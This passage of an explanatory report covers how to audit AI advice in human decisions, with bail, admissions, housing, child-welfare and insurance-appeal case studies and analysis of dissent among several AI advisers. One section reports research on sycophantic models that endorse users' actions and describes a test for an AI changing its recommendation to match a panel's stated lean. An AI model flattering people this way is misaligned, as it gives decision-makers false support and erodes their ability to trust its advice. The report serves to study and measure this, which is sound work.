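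Scores ran from 0 to 24, and the recommendation applied to scores up to 13. After the change in June 2011, defendants who scored just below the cut-off were 12.7 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail than those just above it. Part of that gap arose because judges heard "moderate" for a 13 and "high" for a 14, and because defendants just above the cut-off were more likely to have an earlier felony conviction. Both differences existed before the change, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting that earlier gap leaves 6.2 percentage points attributable to the recommendation.

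Albright then corrects for the new law's requirement that officers mention the risk level, which had been optional. She estimates that judges had already used it in about 80% of cases, so a little of the increase could come from judges who were now hearing it for the first time. That leaves an effect of 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points. Only 16% of defendants just above the line got lenient bail, so this is a 30–40% increase in lenient bail for these marginal cases.

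Judges already had the risk levels in most cases, so the recommendation added little new information about a defendant. Albright's explanation is that advice protects judges from some of the consequences of their mistakes. People can see the error when a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, but not when a judge jails someone who would have stayed out of trouble. A recommendation to release lets the judge share the blame for the visible kind of error with the legislature. People arrested for minor offences with no risk factors are a useful check, because judges could hardly have been surprised to learn that they were low risk. Their rate of lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

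The evidence fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, since Albright had no direct measure of blame. Judges may also have followed the recommendation because the legislature wanted them to, or because they had to give a reason to override it, although a couple of words such as "flight risk" were enough. Under any of these explanations, a judge could change the decision without changing their opinion of the defendant. Asking judges whether the tool had changed their view of a case could therefore miss its influence completely.

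The effects in Kentucky and Wisconsin are similar in size when expressed in percentage points, although Kentucky's is reported as 30–40% and Wisconsin's as a null result. Kentucky's recommendations all pushed towards leniency, so their effect showed up in the totals, whereas Wisconsin's pushed in both directions and could cancel out. Albright's Kentucky data also stop two years after the change, and judges there later drifted back towards their earlier habits.

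### Two scores for the same applicant

Another kind of trial varies the advice itself instead of whether people see it. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports one at a selective US university during the 2021–22 admissions cycle. Because deliberately showing admissions officers a worse score for some applicants would have been unethical, the researchers built two models of similar accuracy, trained on slightly different past data, and chose at random which model's score the officers saw. The two models' scores, on a scale of 1 to 10, differed for 73% of the 19,545 applicants.

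Among these 14,305 applicants, showing the higher of the two scores raised the chance of admission by an estimated 0.42 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.33, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Yet applicants with higher displayed scores were much more likely to be admitted, whichever model the score came from. This is probably because the models had learned from the university's past decisions and picked up on the same qualities as the officers. The correlation alone therefore doesn't show that the scores influenced admissions.

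The result rules out an effect larger than about one percentage point. But only about 4% of these applicants got in when officers saw the lower score, so the higher score could still have raised an applicant's chances by around a quarter. Every application had a score, so the experiment can't show what officers would have decided without one. Lee and colleagues note that the officers may have given the scores little weight, or may have relied on them while ignoring small differences.

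The working conditions probably matter too. The officers were experienced, read essays and reference letters, and treated the score as a rough guide rather than a recommendation.

### Influence without an override or a switch

An AI can also affect a decision before anyone has formed a position to record. Suppose the housing AI chooses which 300 of the 1,000 applications the panel reads in full, and the panel skims the other 700. If the panel never changed its mind after seeing a recommendation, the switch rate would be zero, even though the AI's selection determined which applicants were considered carefully. At the university, officers could use the scores to decide which applications to read first, but no score removed anyone from consideration.

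The housing panel could measure this by fully reading a random 200 of the 700 applications it would normally skim. Suppose it grants 30% of those 200, and 20% of the 500 it only skims. A full reading would then raise the chance of a grant by about 10 percentage points, with a margin of error of 7 points. At that rate, around 50 of the 500 applicants would have missed out because of where the AI placed them. Where everyone reads every file and only the order varies, the auditor can randomize the order and check whether files read earlier do better.

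The wording of a tool's output also affects decisions. Kentucky's judges heard only a defendant's risk label, not the score. A score of 5 was "low" risk and a score of 6 was "moderate", but after June 2011 the recommendation was the same for both. Albright estimates that defendants just inside the "low" group were still 9.9 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail.

The cut-off for a recommendation is also a form of framing. Under Kentucky's cut-off, 90% of cases received a recommendation for lenient bail, although judges had previously granted it in only 32%. To match judges' existing practice, the state would have had to stop recommending leniency at a score of 4 instead of 14. Either cut-off could be used with the same risk scores, so the choice between them was political. An auditor who checked only whether the scores predicted misconduct would have missed that choice.

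An auditor can test the effect of wording by randomly assigning reviewers different versions of the same advice. One version might describe a family as "at risk of losing its home within two months", and the other as "securely housed for the next eight weeks". Both can be accurate, and any difference in the grant rate comes from the wording. As in the admissions experiment, the auditor should only use versions that are equally defensible, because the decisions affect real applicants.

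Omissions are the hardest to measure, because a group can't override an option that it never saw. ICE's tool, for instance, stopped recommending release altogether. An AI that prepares a board's papers can leave out a supplier or a risk, and its summaries can drop members' opinions. An independent reader can list the options and issues in the source material that deserve attention, then check which ones the AI's briefing covers. If the reader lists 20 and the briefing covers 14 of them, the briefing left out 30%.

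That figure has to be compared with what people leave out when they prepare the papers themselves, since no agenda covers everything. It also measures omission rather than influence, because members may raise the missing issues on their own. The minutes can show how many of the six they raised. If they raised five, the briefing had little effect on the agenda, but if they raised none, it may have narrowed the discussion, or members may have considered the issues unimportant. It would help to distinguish between these explanations if a second person prepared a briefing without AI for a few randomly chosen meetings, but a board that meets ten times a year would take years to produce enough cases for a clear answer.

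## Whether following or overriding the advice was right

When the housing panel and the AI disagreed, the panel adopted the AI's view in 70 cases and kept its own in 80. The blind review of the files shows how often each choice was right.

### Four outcomes

| | Advice was right | Advice was wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel followed it | 802 | 118 | 920 |
| Panel overrode it | 38 | 42 | 80 |
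| Total | 840 | 160 | 1,000 |

Appropriate reliance means following right advice and overriding wrong advice. The panel did this in 844 of 1,000 cases. It relied too much on the AI in the 118 cases where it followed wrong advice, and too little in the 38 where it overrode right advice. Those 38 were harmful overrides, which replace a right recommendation with a wrong decision. The panel also made 42 corrective overrides, which replace a wrong recommendation with a right decision.

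The resulting rate of 84% overstates how well the panel used the advice, because in 757 of those cases it had already reached the right answer and the AI agreed. The 118 cases in which the panel followed wrong advice also overstate the harm the advice did, since in 93 of them the panel had made the same mistake before seeing the advice. The 150 disagreements are more informative. The panel can only grant or refuse, so in each of these cases either the panel or the AI was right. The panel switched to the AI's answer in 70 of them, which corrected a mistake in 45 cases and introduced one in 25.

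| Who decides | Errors where panel and AI agreed | Errors where they disagreed | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel alone | 93 | 83 | 176 |
| AI alone | 93 | 67 | 160 |
| Panel with the AI's advice | 93 | 63 | 156 |
| Someone who always picks the right side | 93 | 0 | 93 |

Without advice, the panel would have made 83 errors, including 45 that it corrected by switching to the AI's answer and 38 that it kept by overriding correct advice. The AI was wrong in 67 cases, including 42 where the panel rightly overrode it and 25 where the panel gave up a right answer to follow it. With advice, the panel made 63 errors, consisting of the 38 harmful overrides and the 25 right answers it gave up.

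The panel made 20 fewer errors with the AI's advice than without it. But it overrode the advice 8% of the time, and its final decisions had only 4 fewer errors than the advice itself. If these cases are a sample of the panel's work, the margin of error is about 16 for the first difference and about 18 for the second. An auditor could therefore conclude that the advice reduces the panel's errors, but not that the panel's decisions are more accurate than the advice.

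*Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) uses similar accounting. It starts with the loss from adopting all the advice automatically, then adds or subtracts the effect of people's departures from it (here 160 + 38 − 42 = 156). It also cites a review of 53 articles that measured people alone, an algorithm alone, and people with the algorithm's help; people with help did best in only 16. In the paper's own online hiring experiment, the most successful algorithm was based on the assumption that people would follow it only when unsure. People who had its advice did better than unaided people and better than any algorithm alone.

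Counting errors treats them all as equally bad. Suppose that 34 of the panel's 60 overrides of advice to refuse were corrective, as were 8 of its 20 overrides of advice to grant. The AI alone would have made 100 wrong refusals and 60 wrong grants. With the overrides, there were 78 of each, which is 22 fewer wrong refusals but 18 more wrong grants. If a wrong refusal counts twice as much as a wrong grant because it may leave a family homeless, the overrides reduced the total harm by 10% (from 260 to 234), compared with 2.5% if the errors are weighted equally.

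### Outcomes that nobody sees

A blind review can settle a housing case if the file contains the facts that decide who qualifies. A bail decision depends on a prediction, which is tested by what the defendant does after release. Nobody learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released, so the true outcome is visible only for cases decided one way, a problem called selective labels.

One remedy is to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same risk score. But the judge may have jailed them for a reason the score leaves out, such as a threat to a witness, in which case they were more dangerous than those released with the same score.

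Random assignment of cases gives a better estimate. Suppose a court randomly assigns cases to three judges, so that each gets 1,000 similar defendants, and an algorithm recommends releasing all 3,000.

| Judge | Defendants released | Misconduct among those released |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 700 | 77 (11%) |
| Moderate | 800 | 96 (12%) |
| Lenient | 900 | 117 (13%) |

The misconduct rate rises by 1 percentage point for every extra 10 percentage points of defendants released. A judge who released everyone would therefore see a rate of about 14%, or 140 of the 1,000 defendants. The defendants the strict judge released account for 77 of those 140, so about 63 of the 300 people in jail would have committed misconduct if released. The other 237 detentions were harmful overrides. Assuming that jailed defendants behave like released ones would have given 33 justified detentions instead of 63.

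This method can't show which 237 people should have gone free. It also assumes that the trend continues beyond the most lenient judge, an assumption that matters less if that judge releases nearly everyone.

### The bail judges who beat the algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang developed a fuller version of this method in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. They applied it to 37,855 bail cases from a large mid-Atlantic US city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's judges work in rotating shifts, so which judge a defendant gets is more or less random. The 62 judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

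A judge may override the algorithm simply because she wants to release fewer people than its designers did, which is a difference in policy, not skill. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct would have occurred if the court had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. They made these estimates by repeating the extrapolation for a range of score cut-offs.

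On average, the misconduct rate was 2.4 percentage points (15%) higher under the judges than under the algorithm. Ninety percent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69% did worse than if they had chosen at random whom to release. Of the defendants the judges released, 15.9% missed a court date or were arrested again. The researchers estimate that this figure would have been 14.7% if the judges had released everyone. The total number of incidents would still have risen, from about 13 to 14.7 per 100 defendants, because more people would have been free.

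The other 10% did better. The researchers found that the more skilled judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the less skilled ones, and for defendants with similar scores and criminal records, so an override rate would not have distinguished the two groups. Neither would the judges' experience, race, gender or political affiliation. The only statistically significant difference in background was that former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the skilled group.

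The groups seem to have differed mainly in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. Less skilled judges were more likely to jail people who had no phone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were also more likely to release people charged with violence against an adult, a charge that predicted misconduct. They set money bail more often, whereas skilled judges more often ordered supervision or drug and alcohol conditions.

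Less skilled judges also reacted more strongly to irrelevant events. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while skilled judges' rate barely changed after such cases. In a survey, the less skilled judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, and the skilled ones to mental health, substance abuse and ability to pay.

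These explanations are tentative. The estimates for individual judges are noisy, and the researchers counted a judge as skilled unless there was at least a 90% probability that the judge did worse than the algorithm. But judges' performance in earlier cases predicted their performance in later ones, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for noise, so the differences were not just luck. The results changed little when the researchers counted only new arrests or weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society.

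Without random assignment, the researchers could have concluded only that between 0% and 98% of judges did worse than the algorithm. That range comes from assuming either that every jailed defendant would have behaved well if released or that every one would have behaved badly.

The 90% figure may not apply to other courts. These judges usually decided from a written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes, so they had little chance to learn anything that the algorithm had missed. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that in Wisconsin's randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, the tool's recommendations were wrong more often than the judge's unaided decisions, because it recommended cash bail too readily. They also cite an analysis of other bail data that assumes less about what judges want to achieve and finds that at least 20% of them make systematic errors of prediction,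 though the true share could be much higher.

### When the score itself was wrong

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a software fault created something close to a planted-error test. Child-welfare hotline workers there decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that rates each case's risk from 1 to 20. When the predicted risk that a child would have to leave home reached 18, the tool labelled the case a mandatory investigation, and workers needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. The county later discovered that the software had been miscalculating some inputs, for example returning zeros where the records had other values.

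In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the scores that hotline workers saw with the scores they should have seen. The workers investigated 66% of all cases with the mandatory label, but 57% of those mislabelled as mandatory. They were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the rest. Social workers who then visited the families accepted for services more than half of the cases whose scores had been too low, against 15% of the others. This suggests that the hotline workers had good reason to override the score.

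Workers still investigated most of the cases mistakenly given the mandatory label, and below the top of the scale they showed little sign of noticing scores that were too high. A "correct" score was also only what the model would have predicted with the right inputs, and it could still be wrong. Selective labels are a problem here too, because social workers visited only the families the hotline chose to investigate, so nobody knows how many children in the other families needed help.

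De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest two reasons why the workers noticed many of the wrong scores. The workers could still open the records behind the score, where the information was correct, and they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The study could not test either explanation. Staff who have only worked with a score may be less able to notice when it is wrong.

An organisation can also try to improve overrides by limiting their number. *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 553 workers at a Chinese company that runs more than 59,000 vending machines. An AI system decided how much of each product to restock. The researchers randomly assigned workers to be allowed no overrides, unlimited overrides, or at most two reductions per machine.

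Unlimited overrides cut inventory by 1.95% but also cut sales by 1.19%. With the limit, overrides cut inventory by 1.28% without reducing sales, because workers chose better products to override. The company could compare total sales under the three rules, so it didn't have to decide whether any single override was right. A public body could use the same design if it had an outcome as easy to measure as sales.

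A limit on overrides is harder to defend when they affect people's rights. Suppose the housing panel could make only 40 overrides and chose the ones it was surest about. If 28 were corrective and 12 harmful, total errors would fall from 156 to 144. But 14 applicants whose cases the panel would have corrected would get the wrong decision because it had used up its quota. The panel could get some of the benefit without that injustice by asking a second person to check the overrides it is least sure about.

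### What appeals show

People who appeal may know facts that neither the AI nor the panel had, and their appeals are often the only evidence of error available to outsiders. Medicare Advantage provides a large public record of appeals. Its private insurance plans cover 33 million people in the US federal health programme for older and disabled people, and they often require approval before treatment. Some insurers use AI to review the requests for approval. The published figures don't separate decisions that involved AI from those that didn't, so they can't show how well any particular system performs.

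KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests that year, or 7.7%. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of those they reconsidered. According to the newest figures, in KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), six large insurers denied 12% of non-urgent requests in 2025 and overturned 67% of appealed denials. The two sets of figures cover different insurers and types of request, so the lower overturn rate in 2025 doesn't prove that anything changed.

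The rate can be even higher for particular services. In *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) examined requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. Patients and providers appealed 18% of denials and won 95% of those appeals. They won 97% of appeals against denials issued by naviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group. According to MedCity News (2026), an industry group called the data outdated, and insurers have since promised to improve their procedures.

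The share of decisions reversed on appeal is not the same as an error rate, but it is sometimes presented as one. In a class action against UnitedHealth, the plaintiffs say in their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) that the company denied care on the basis of an AI model with a "90% error rate", a figure that comes from the share of denials reversed on appeal. The case is ongoing, and in March 2026 a federal judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over internal records about the algorithm, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*.

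The 2024 figures show why the two rates differ. Out of every 100 denials, people appealed 11.5, of which insurers overturned about 9.3 and upheld 2.2. Nobody re-examined the remaining 88.5. Even if every appeal reached the right result, the share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 9% to 98%.

People who appeal are probably more likely to have a strong case or a doctor who will help them. Some win because they supply a document missing from the original request, so the first decision may have been reasonable on the evidence at the time. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer, and KFF notes that this may encourage insurers to look more closely at appeals. Medicaid managed care plans, the equivalent for people on low incomes, do not automatically send upheld denials to outside medical review, and insurers overturned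 only 47% of appealed denials in 2025.

A random sample of all denials gives a better estimate of the error rate than appealed denials do. HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) used a random sample of 250 denials from one week in June 2019 and found that 13% met Medicare's coverage rules, as Advisory Board (2022) reports. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. In 2019, insurers overturned more than 80% of appealed denials. They reversed only about 3% of all denials in the sample, so at least three-quarters of the wrong ones stood.

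The same thing could happen with the housing panel. It refused 560 applications, 78 (14%) of them wrongly. If 56 applicants appeal and 28 win, the overturn rate is 50%, and the other 50 wrongly refused applicants never get a correction. The 78 applicants who wrongly received a tenancy have no reason to appeal, so those errors don't show up in appeals.

Appeals are more useful to an auditor who knows how many there were and what the AI advised in each case. US insurers only have to publish percentages, and KFF points out that an insurer reporting that 0% of appeals succeeded may have had no appeals. The auditor should also review a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed. If 8% of those were wrong, most of the wrong refusals probably went to people who never appealed, and comparing appeal rates between groups may show which groups those people belong to.

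### Decisions with no agreed right answer

Bail suits this kind of research because judges in the city that Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied may legally pursue only one aim, preventing misconduct before trial. Sentencing and university admissions have several legitimate aims, so a decision that departs from a score isn't necessarily an error. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi add that it is hard to measure whether a legal opinion is correct or an award of damages is appropriate.

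An auditor can start by separating the parts of a decision that have a right answer from those that don't. In a housing case, the applicant's income and the number of children are facts. Whether the family will lose its home within two months is a prediction that someone can check later, at least for families who don't get help. How much weight illness should have compared with overcrowding is a value judgement. The auditor can measure accuracy for the facts and some of the predictions. For the value judgements, the auditor can check whether the AI applied the weights the housing authority had publicly adopted.

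For the value judgements, several reviewers are better than one. Suppose three reviewers independently assess the panel's 80 overrides, and all three consider 30 corrective and 20 harmful but disagree about the other 30. The auditor can then report that between 38% and 75% of the overrides were corrective, depending on how many of the disputed cases count as corrective. This range is wide, but reporting it avoids presenting one reviewer's opinion as fact. The panel can also learn from the 20 overrides that all three reviewers considered harmful.

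Consistency is another partial substitute for accuracy. The auditor could give 100 old files to a second panel that knows neither the first panel's decisions nor the AI's advice. If the two panels agree in 80 cases, the auditor can't reasonably expect the AI to agree with either of them much more often than that. The auditor can also give the AI the same file twice, or change an irrelevant detail, and see whether the answer changes. This test can reveal arbitrary decisions, but it can't show that the others are fair, because an AI that always undervalues illness is also consistent.

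The auditor can also examine how the panel reached its decision. An applicant is entitled to expect the panel to read the evidence, consider the factors required by law and give reasons that fit the facts. A panel that fails to do so has treated the applicant badly, even if its decision is defensible. The auditor can check this from the file, although a panel that knows about the check may write better reasons without considering the case more carefully.

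Company boards rarely face the same decision twice, so they can't build up a table of right and wrong advice, but they can record forecasts. Before voting on an acquisition, the directors and the AI could each estimate the chance that the target's revenue will grow next year. If the AI says 80%, the directors say 60% and revenue grows, their Brier scores (the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if revenue grows and 0 if it doesn't) are 0.04 and 0.16. Lower is better, and a few dozen such forecasts would begin to show whose judgement deserves more weight. The board should choose questions whose answers it can find out even if it rejects the deal. Otherwise it will run into the selective-labels problem again, because it will learn only from the companies it buys.

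## Dissent from the majority

When AI takes part in a group's decisions, the AI can disagree with the human majority, several AIs can disagree with one another, and people can go on disagreeing after the AI has given its view. More of one kind of disagreement doesn't guarantee more of the others. For example, a junior director may keep quiet even if the board's AI argues against every proposal.

### When the AI disagrees with people

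The AI dissent rate is the share of cases in which the AI's answer differs from the human majority's position before receiving advice. In the housing example it is 15% (150 of 1,000 cases). The AI was right in 83 of those 150 cases (55%, with a margin of error of 8 percentage points), so it may have been no more reliable than the panel when the two disagreed. Its dissent was still informative, because the panel's first answer was wrong in only 176 of the 1,000 cases, and an AI that contradicted the panel in 150 cases chosen at random would have been right about 26 times.

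The AI missed the panel's other 93 errors because it made the same ones. If the two had erred independently, they would have shared only about 28 errors (17.6% × 16% × 1,000) and disagreed in about 280 cases. The overlap may be because some cases are hard for everyone, or because the AI learned from the panel's past decisions, including the bad ones.

An AI that is right 84% of the time could disagree with this panel in anywhere from 1.6% to 33.6% of cases. At the lower end, the panel also makes all 160 of the AI's errors, so the AI can correct only the panel's other 16 errors. At the upper end, the AI is right every time the panel is wrong, but it also contradicts the panel in 160 cases that the panel got right. Whether that helps depends on how well the panel can tell correct dissents from mistaken ones, so no dissent rate is good in itself.

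A dissent rate near zero can also be a sign of flattery. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. Participants rated the flattering answers as better and put more trust in the models that gave them. The study was about personal advice, but a panel that chooses its AI by how much members like it could have the same problem.

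An auditor can test for flattery by giving the housing AI the same 100 files twice, once with a note that the panel leans towards a grant and once with a note that it leans towards a refusal. If the AI changes its recommendation to match the note in 14 files, its agreement with the panel in those cases gives no independent support for the panel's view. The simplest protection is to have the AI record its advice before it learns what the panel thinks.

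The director who tells an AI to argue against every acquisition gets a dissent rate of 100%, which doesn't help identify bad deals, although some of the arguments may be useful. The head of the board-software company Diligent told Birchall that giving the devil's advocate's job to an AI lets boards avoid "awkward" arguments.

Research on human groups suggests that the awkwardness of dissent may be worth tolerating. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared sincere dissenters with people told to play the part, and found that sincere dissent led groups to produce more and better ideas. Nemeth also found that role-played dissent could prompt people to think of further support for the view they already held. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues,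 2026) adds that an appointed devil's advocate cannot accurately represent objections that members have kept to themselves.

Nemeth's participants were reacting to other people, and it is unclear what would make an AI's objection sincere. A board can at least ask the AI for a recommendation before assigning it a side. If the AI recommends the deal and then argues against it on request, the directors know that the objections are an exercise. They have more reason to take the objections seriously if the AI had already advised against the deal in its initial recommendation. Only that initial recommendation should count towards the dissent rate.

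### When several AIs disagree with one another

Some organisations put the same question to several AIs and follow the majority. If the AIs err independently and each is right more often than not, a larger panel has a more reliable majority. It also looks divided more often, as Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, show. They define a visible split as a vote with at least two advisers on each side, because a lone dissenter could simply have made a mistake. For yes-or-no questions and equally accurate, independent advisers, its probability is:

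P(split) = 1 − q^(K−1) × (Kp + q) − p^(K−1) × (Kq + p)

K is the number of advisers, p is the chance that each is right, and q = 1 − p is the chance that each is wrong. The formula subtracts the chance that at most one adviser is right and the chance that at most one is wrong.

If 20 independent AI advisers are each 90% accurate, all of them are right in 12.2% of votes and exactly one is wrong in 27.0%. In the remaining 60.8%, at least two dissent from the majority, even though the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time. An office that sent every vote with two or more dissenters to a human reviewer would therefore refer about 608 of every 1,000 cases, nearly all of which the AI majority had decided correctly.

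When advisers are less accurate, a visible split can become more likely than a correct majority. This happens with 14 or more advisers if each is 70% accurate, and with 6 or more if each is 60% accurate. Sasahara and colleagues prove that it never happens if each adviser is at least 80% accurate.

The size of the majority's lead is more informative than whether the vote was split. With 14 advisers who are each 70% accurate, the majority is right 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time when the vote is 8–6. If the advisers' errors are independent, opposing votes cancel out, so an 8–6 vote provides the same evidence as a 2–0 vote. Users therefore have good reason to be less confident after a narrow vote.

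### The dissent deficit and shared errors

These calculations assume that advisers err independently, but language models often share training data and methods, which can lead them to make the same mistakes. Sasahara and colleagues call the result a dissent deficit, meaning that advisers disagree less than they would if their errors were independent, after allowing for easy questions and unequal accuracy.

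That allowance can be large. Suppose the 20 advisers answer 1,000 questions, half of them easy (98% accuracy) and half harder (82%). Average accuracy is still 90%, but the expected number of visible splits falls from 608 to about 479 because the advisers nearly always agree on the easy questions. If an auditor observes 300 splits, the dissent deficit is about 179 rather than 308. By chance alone, the count would rarely differ from 479 by more than about 17.

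The auditor needs a way to identify hard questions that doesn't rely on the AIs' answers, such as measuring how often experienced caseworkers get them wrong. Otherwise, a question that all the AIs get wrong because of a shared flaw will look hard, and the adjustment for difficulty, which is meant to reveal such flaws, will hide this one.

Shared errors matter most when the advisers are unanimous. Suppose the housing office uses five AIs, each 84% accurate. If they err independently, the majority is wrong in about 32 of 1,000 cases, and all five are wrong together in only about one case in 9,500. If the five are copies of one model, all five are wrong together in 160 of 1,000 cases. The panel would see them agree every time and could not tell from the votes alone which answers to doubt.

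*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how much the errors of more than 350 models overlap. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models picking wrong answers at random would match a third of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs, so buying from two vendors doesn't guarantee an independent second opinion.

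Sasahara and colleagues cite another measurement, in which pairs of similarly accurate frontier models disagreed on 16–38% of multiple-choice questions. Two models can give different answers to such a question and both be wrong, so neither measurement shows how often models would be wrong together on yes-or-no decisions like housing grants.

When a decision has only two possible answers, an auditor can calculate how often two AIs are wrong together from their error rates and the number of disagreements. Suppose each AI is wrong in 160 of 1,000 cases and they disagree in 120. Exactly one of them is wrong in each disagreement, which accounts for 120 of their 320 errors. The other 200 errors occur in cases where both are wrong, so there are 100 such cases. If their errors were independent, there would be about 26. A panel that treats the second AI as an independent check on the first would be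 much too confident when they agree. Sasahara and colleagues cite experiments in which both individuals and small groups often made this mistake.

### How people use a divided panel of AIs

*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested how people use advice from several AIs. Across two studies, 348 people recruited through a crowdsourcing platform predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet their partner again. They gave a first answer, saw advice from one, three or five AIs with short explanations, and then gave a final answer.

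The advisers were simple decision trees that each got exactly 35 of 50 test cases right, so participants who saw five didn't have better individual advisers than those who saw one. A language model wrote the trees' explanations. Participants' final answers were more accurate with three AIs than with one, but five brought no further gain.

If the trees had erred independently, a simple majority vote would have been right 78% of the time with three trees and 84% with five. The trees learned from the same 500 cases, so they probably shared errors, and adding trees probably improved the majority vote by less than that. People may also have used the extra advice badly. Tsuchiya and Baba cite earlier research in which simple averages or majority votes usually beat people's own choice of which advice to follow.

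When the AIs largely agreed, participants relied on them too much. A single dissenting AI reduced the pressure to conform, while wide disagreement confused participants and made them worse at deciding when to follow the advice. The formula for independent advisers gives a rough standard for judging these reactions.

| Vote among five independent advisers, each 70% accurate | How often it occurs | Chance that the majority is right |
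|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 17% | 99% |
| 4–1 | 39% | 93% |
| 3–2 | 44% | 70% |

By this standard, one dissenter among five should reduce someone's confidence only a little, but two should reduce it a lot. A 3–2 vote is no stronger evidence than one adviser's opinion, so uncertainty is reasonable. But if the advisers share errors, a 5–0 vote deserves less trust than it gets in the table, and a dissenter who makes people think again may do more good than these figures reflect.

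In their second study, Tsuchiya and Baba also made the advisers seem more human. People found the advisers more useful in some tasks as a result, but the change had no effect on average performance. All the participants worked alone on unfamiliar predictions with little at stake, so a committee whose members can discuss the advice may react differently.

### Whether people still object after the AI has spoken

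An AI can also affect how willing people are to disagree with their colleagues. Suppose five members of the housing panel discuss each case, and in 400 cases one of them disagrees with the other four. The AI's advice matches the majority's view every time, but the panel sees it in only 200 of these cases, chosen at random. The lone member drops the objection in 140 of the cases where the panel sees the advice and in 90 of the cases where it doesn't. Showing the advice therefore caused lone members to drop about 50 more objections, with a margin of error of 19. If 30% of those objections were correct, the panel lost about 15 valid objections.

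A member who drops an objection may still believe it. Lee and colleagues call this compliance, in which people with less power agree in public while disagreeing in private. An auditor could detect it by asking members for a confidential opinion after the vote. If 60 of the 140 members who gave way still thought the decision was wrong, the panel's consensus was much weaker than it appeared in the minutes.

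Lee and colleagues tested two ways AI might help people in this position. They split 96 participants into 24 groups of four, each with three seniors and one junior assigned at random. The groups discussed decisions in a text chat, such as which employee to promote. In one version, an AI joined in after every eight messages to question the emerging consensus. In another, the junior could also send objections privately to the AI, which rephrased them and posted them as its own. Because the AI kept producing its own counterarguments, the seniors couldn't tell which ones came from the junior. The researchers compared both versions with discussions without this support.

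The AI's own counterarguments made the atmosphere more flexible and increased satisfaction. The private channel increased the juniors' participation, but they felt less safe speaking up and less satisfied. An organisation that measured only the number of objections would have judged the private channel a success. Lee and colleagues warn that such a system could marginalise people further by obscuring their dissent or leading others to discount it.

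The experiment included only 24 juniors, who had nothing to fear from their seniors once it was over. It measured psychological safety, engagement, satisfaction and mental workload, but not whether the groups made better decisions. A group can enjoy a discussion without thinking any harder, so the results can't settle whether an AI's counterarguments have the same weakness as Nemeth's role-played dissent.

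When junior members can send objections privately for the AI to raise, the AI's dissent rate is difficult to calculate. A transcript would attribute their objections to the AI, overstating how often it dissented and understating how often people did. The system could keep a sealed log of which messages came from a person and give the auditor only the totals. Even totals could identify someone in a group with one junior member, so the auditor should combine many meetings before publishing any figures. An AI that summarises the discussion could also omit the minority's objections.

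### What is public about SKAI's votes

SKAI, the AI on the board of Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, has a formal vote, so its dissent should be easy to measure. The government, the fund's sole shareholder, appointed it on 26 September 2025. Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) introduces SKAI as an independent digital member with voting rights, built on a Kazakh language model called Alem LLM. *Your country's sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine* (Marabai, 2025) reports that SKAI can vote on matters such as strategy and finance.

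Outsiders can calculate how often SKAI took part in board meetings but not how often it disagreed with other board members, because no item-by-item record of its votes appears to be public. According to Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees*, SKAI took part in six of the seven meetings held between its appointment and the end of 2025. Birchall reports that the fund's chief executive at the time said SKAI "voted on all the items" at its first meeting.

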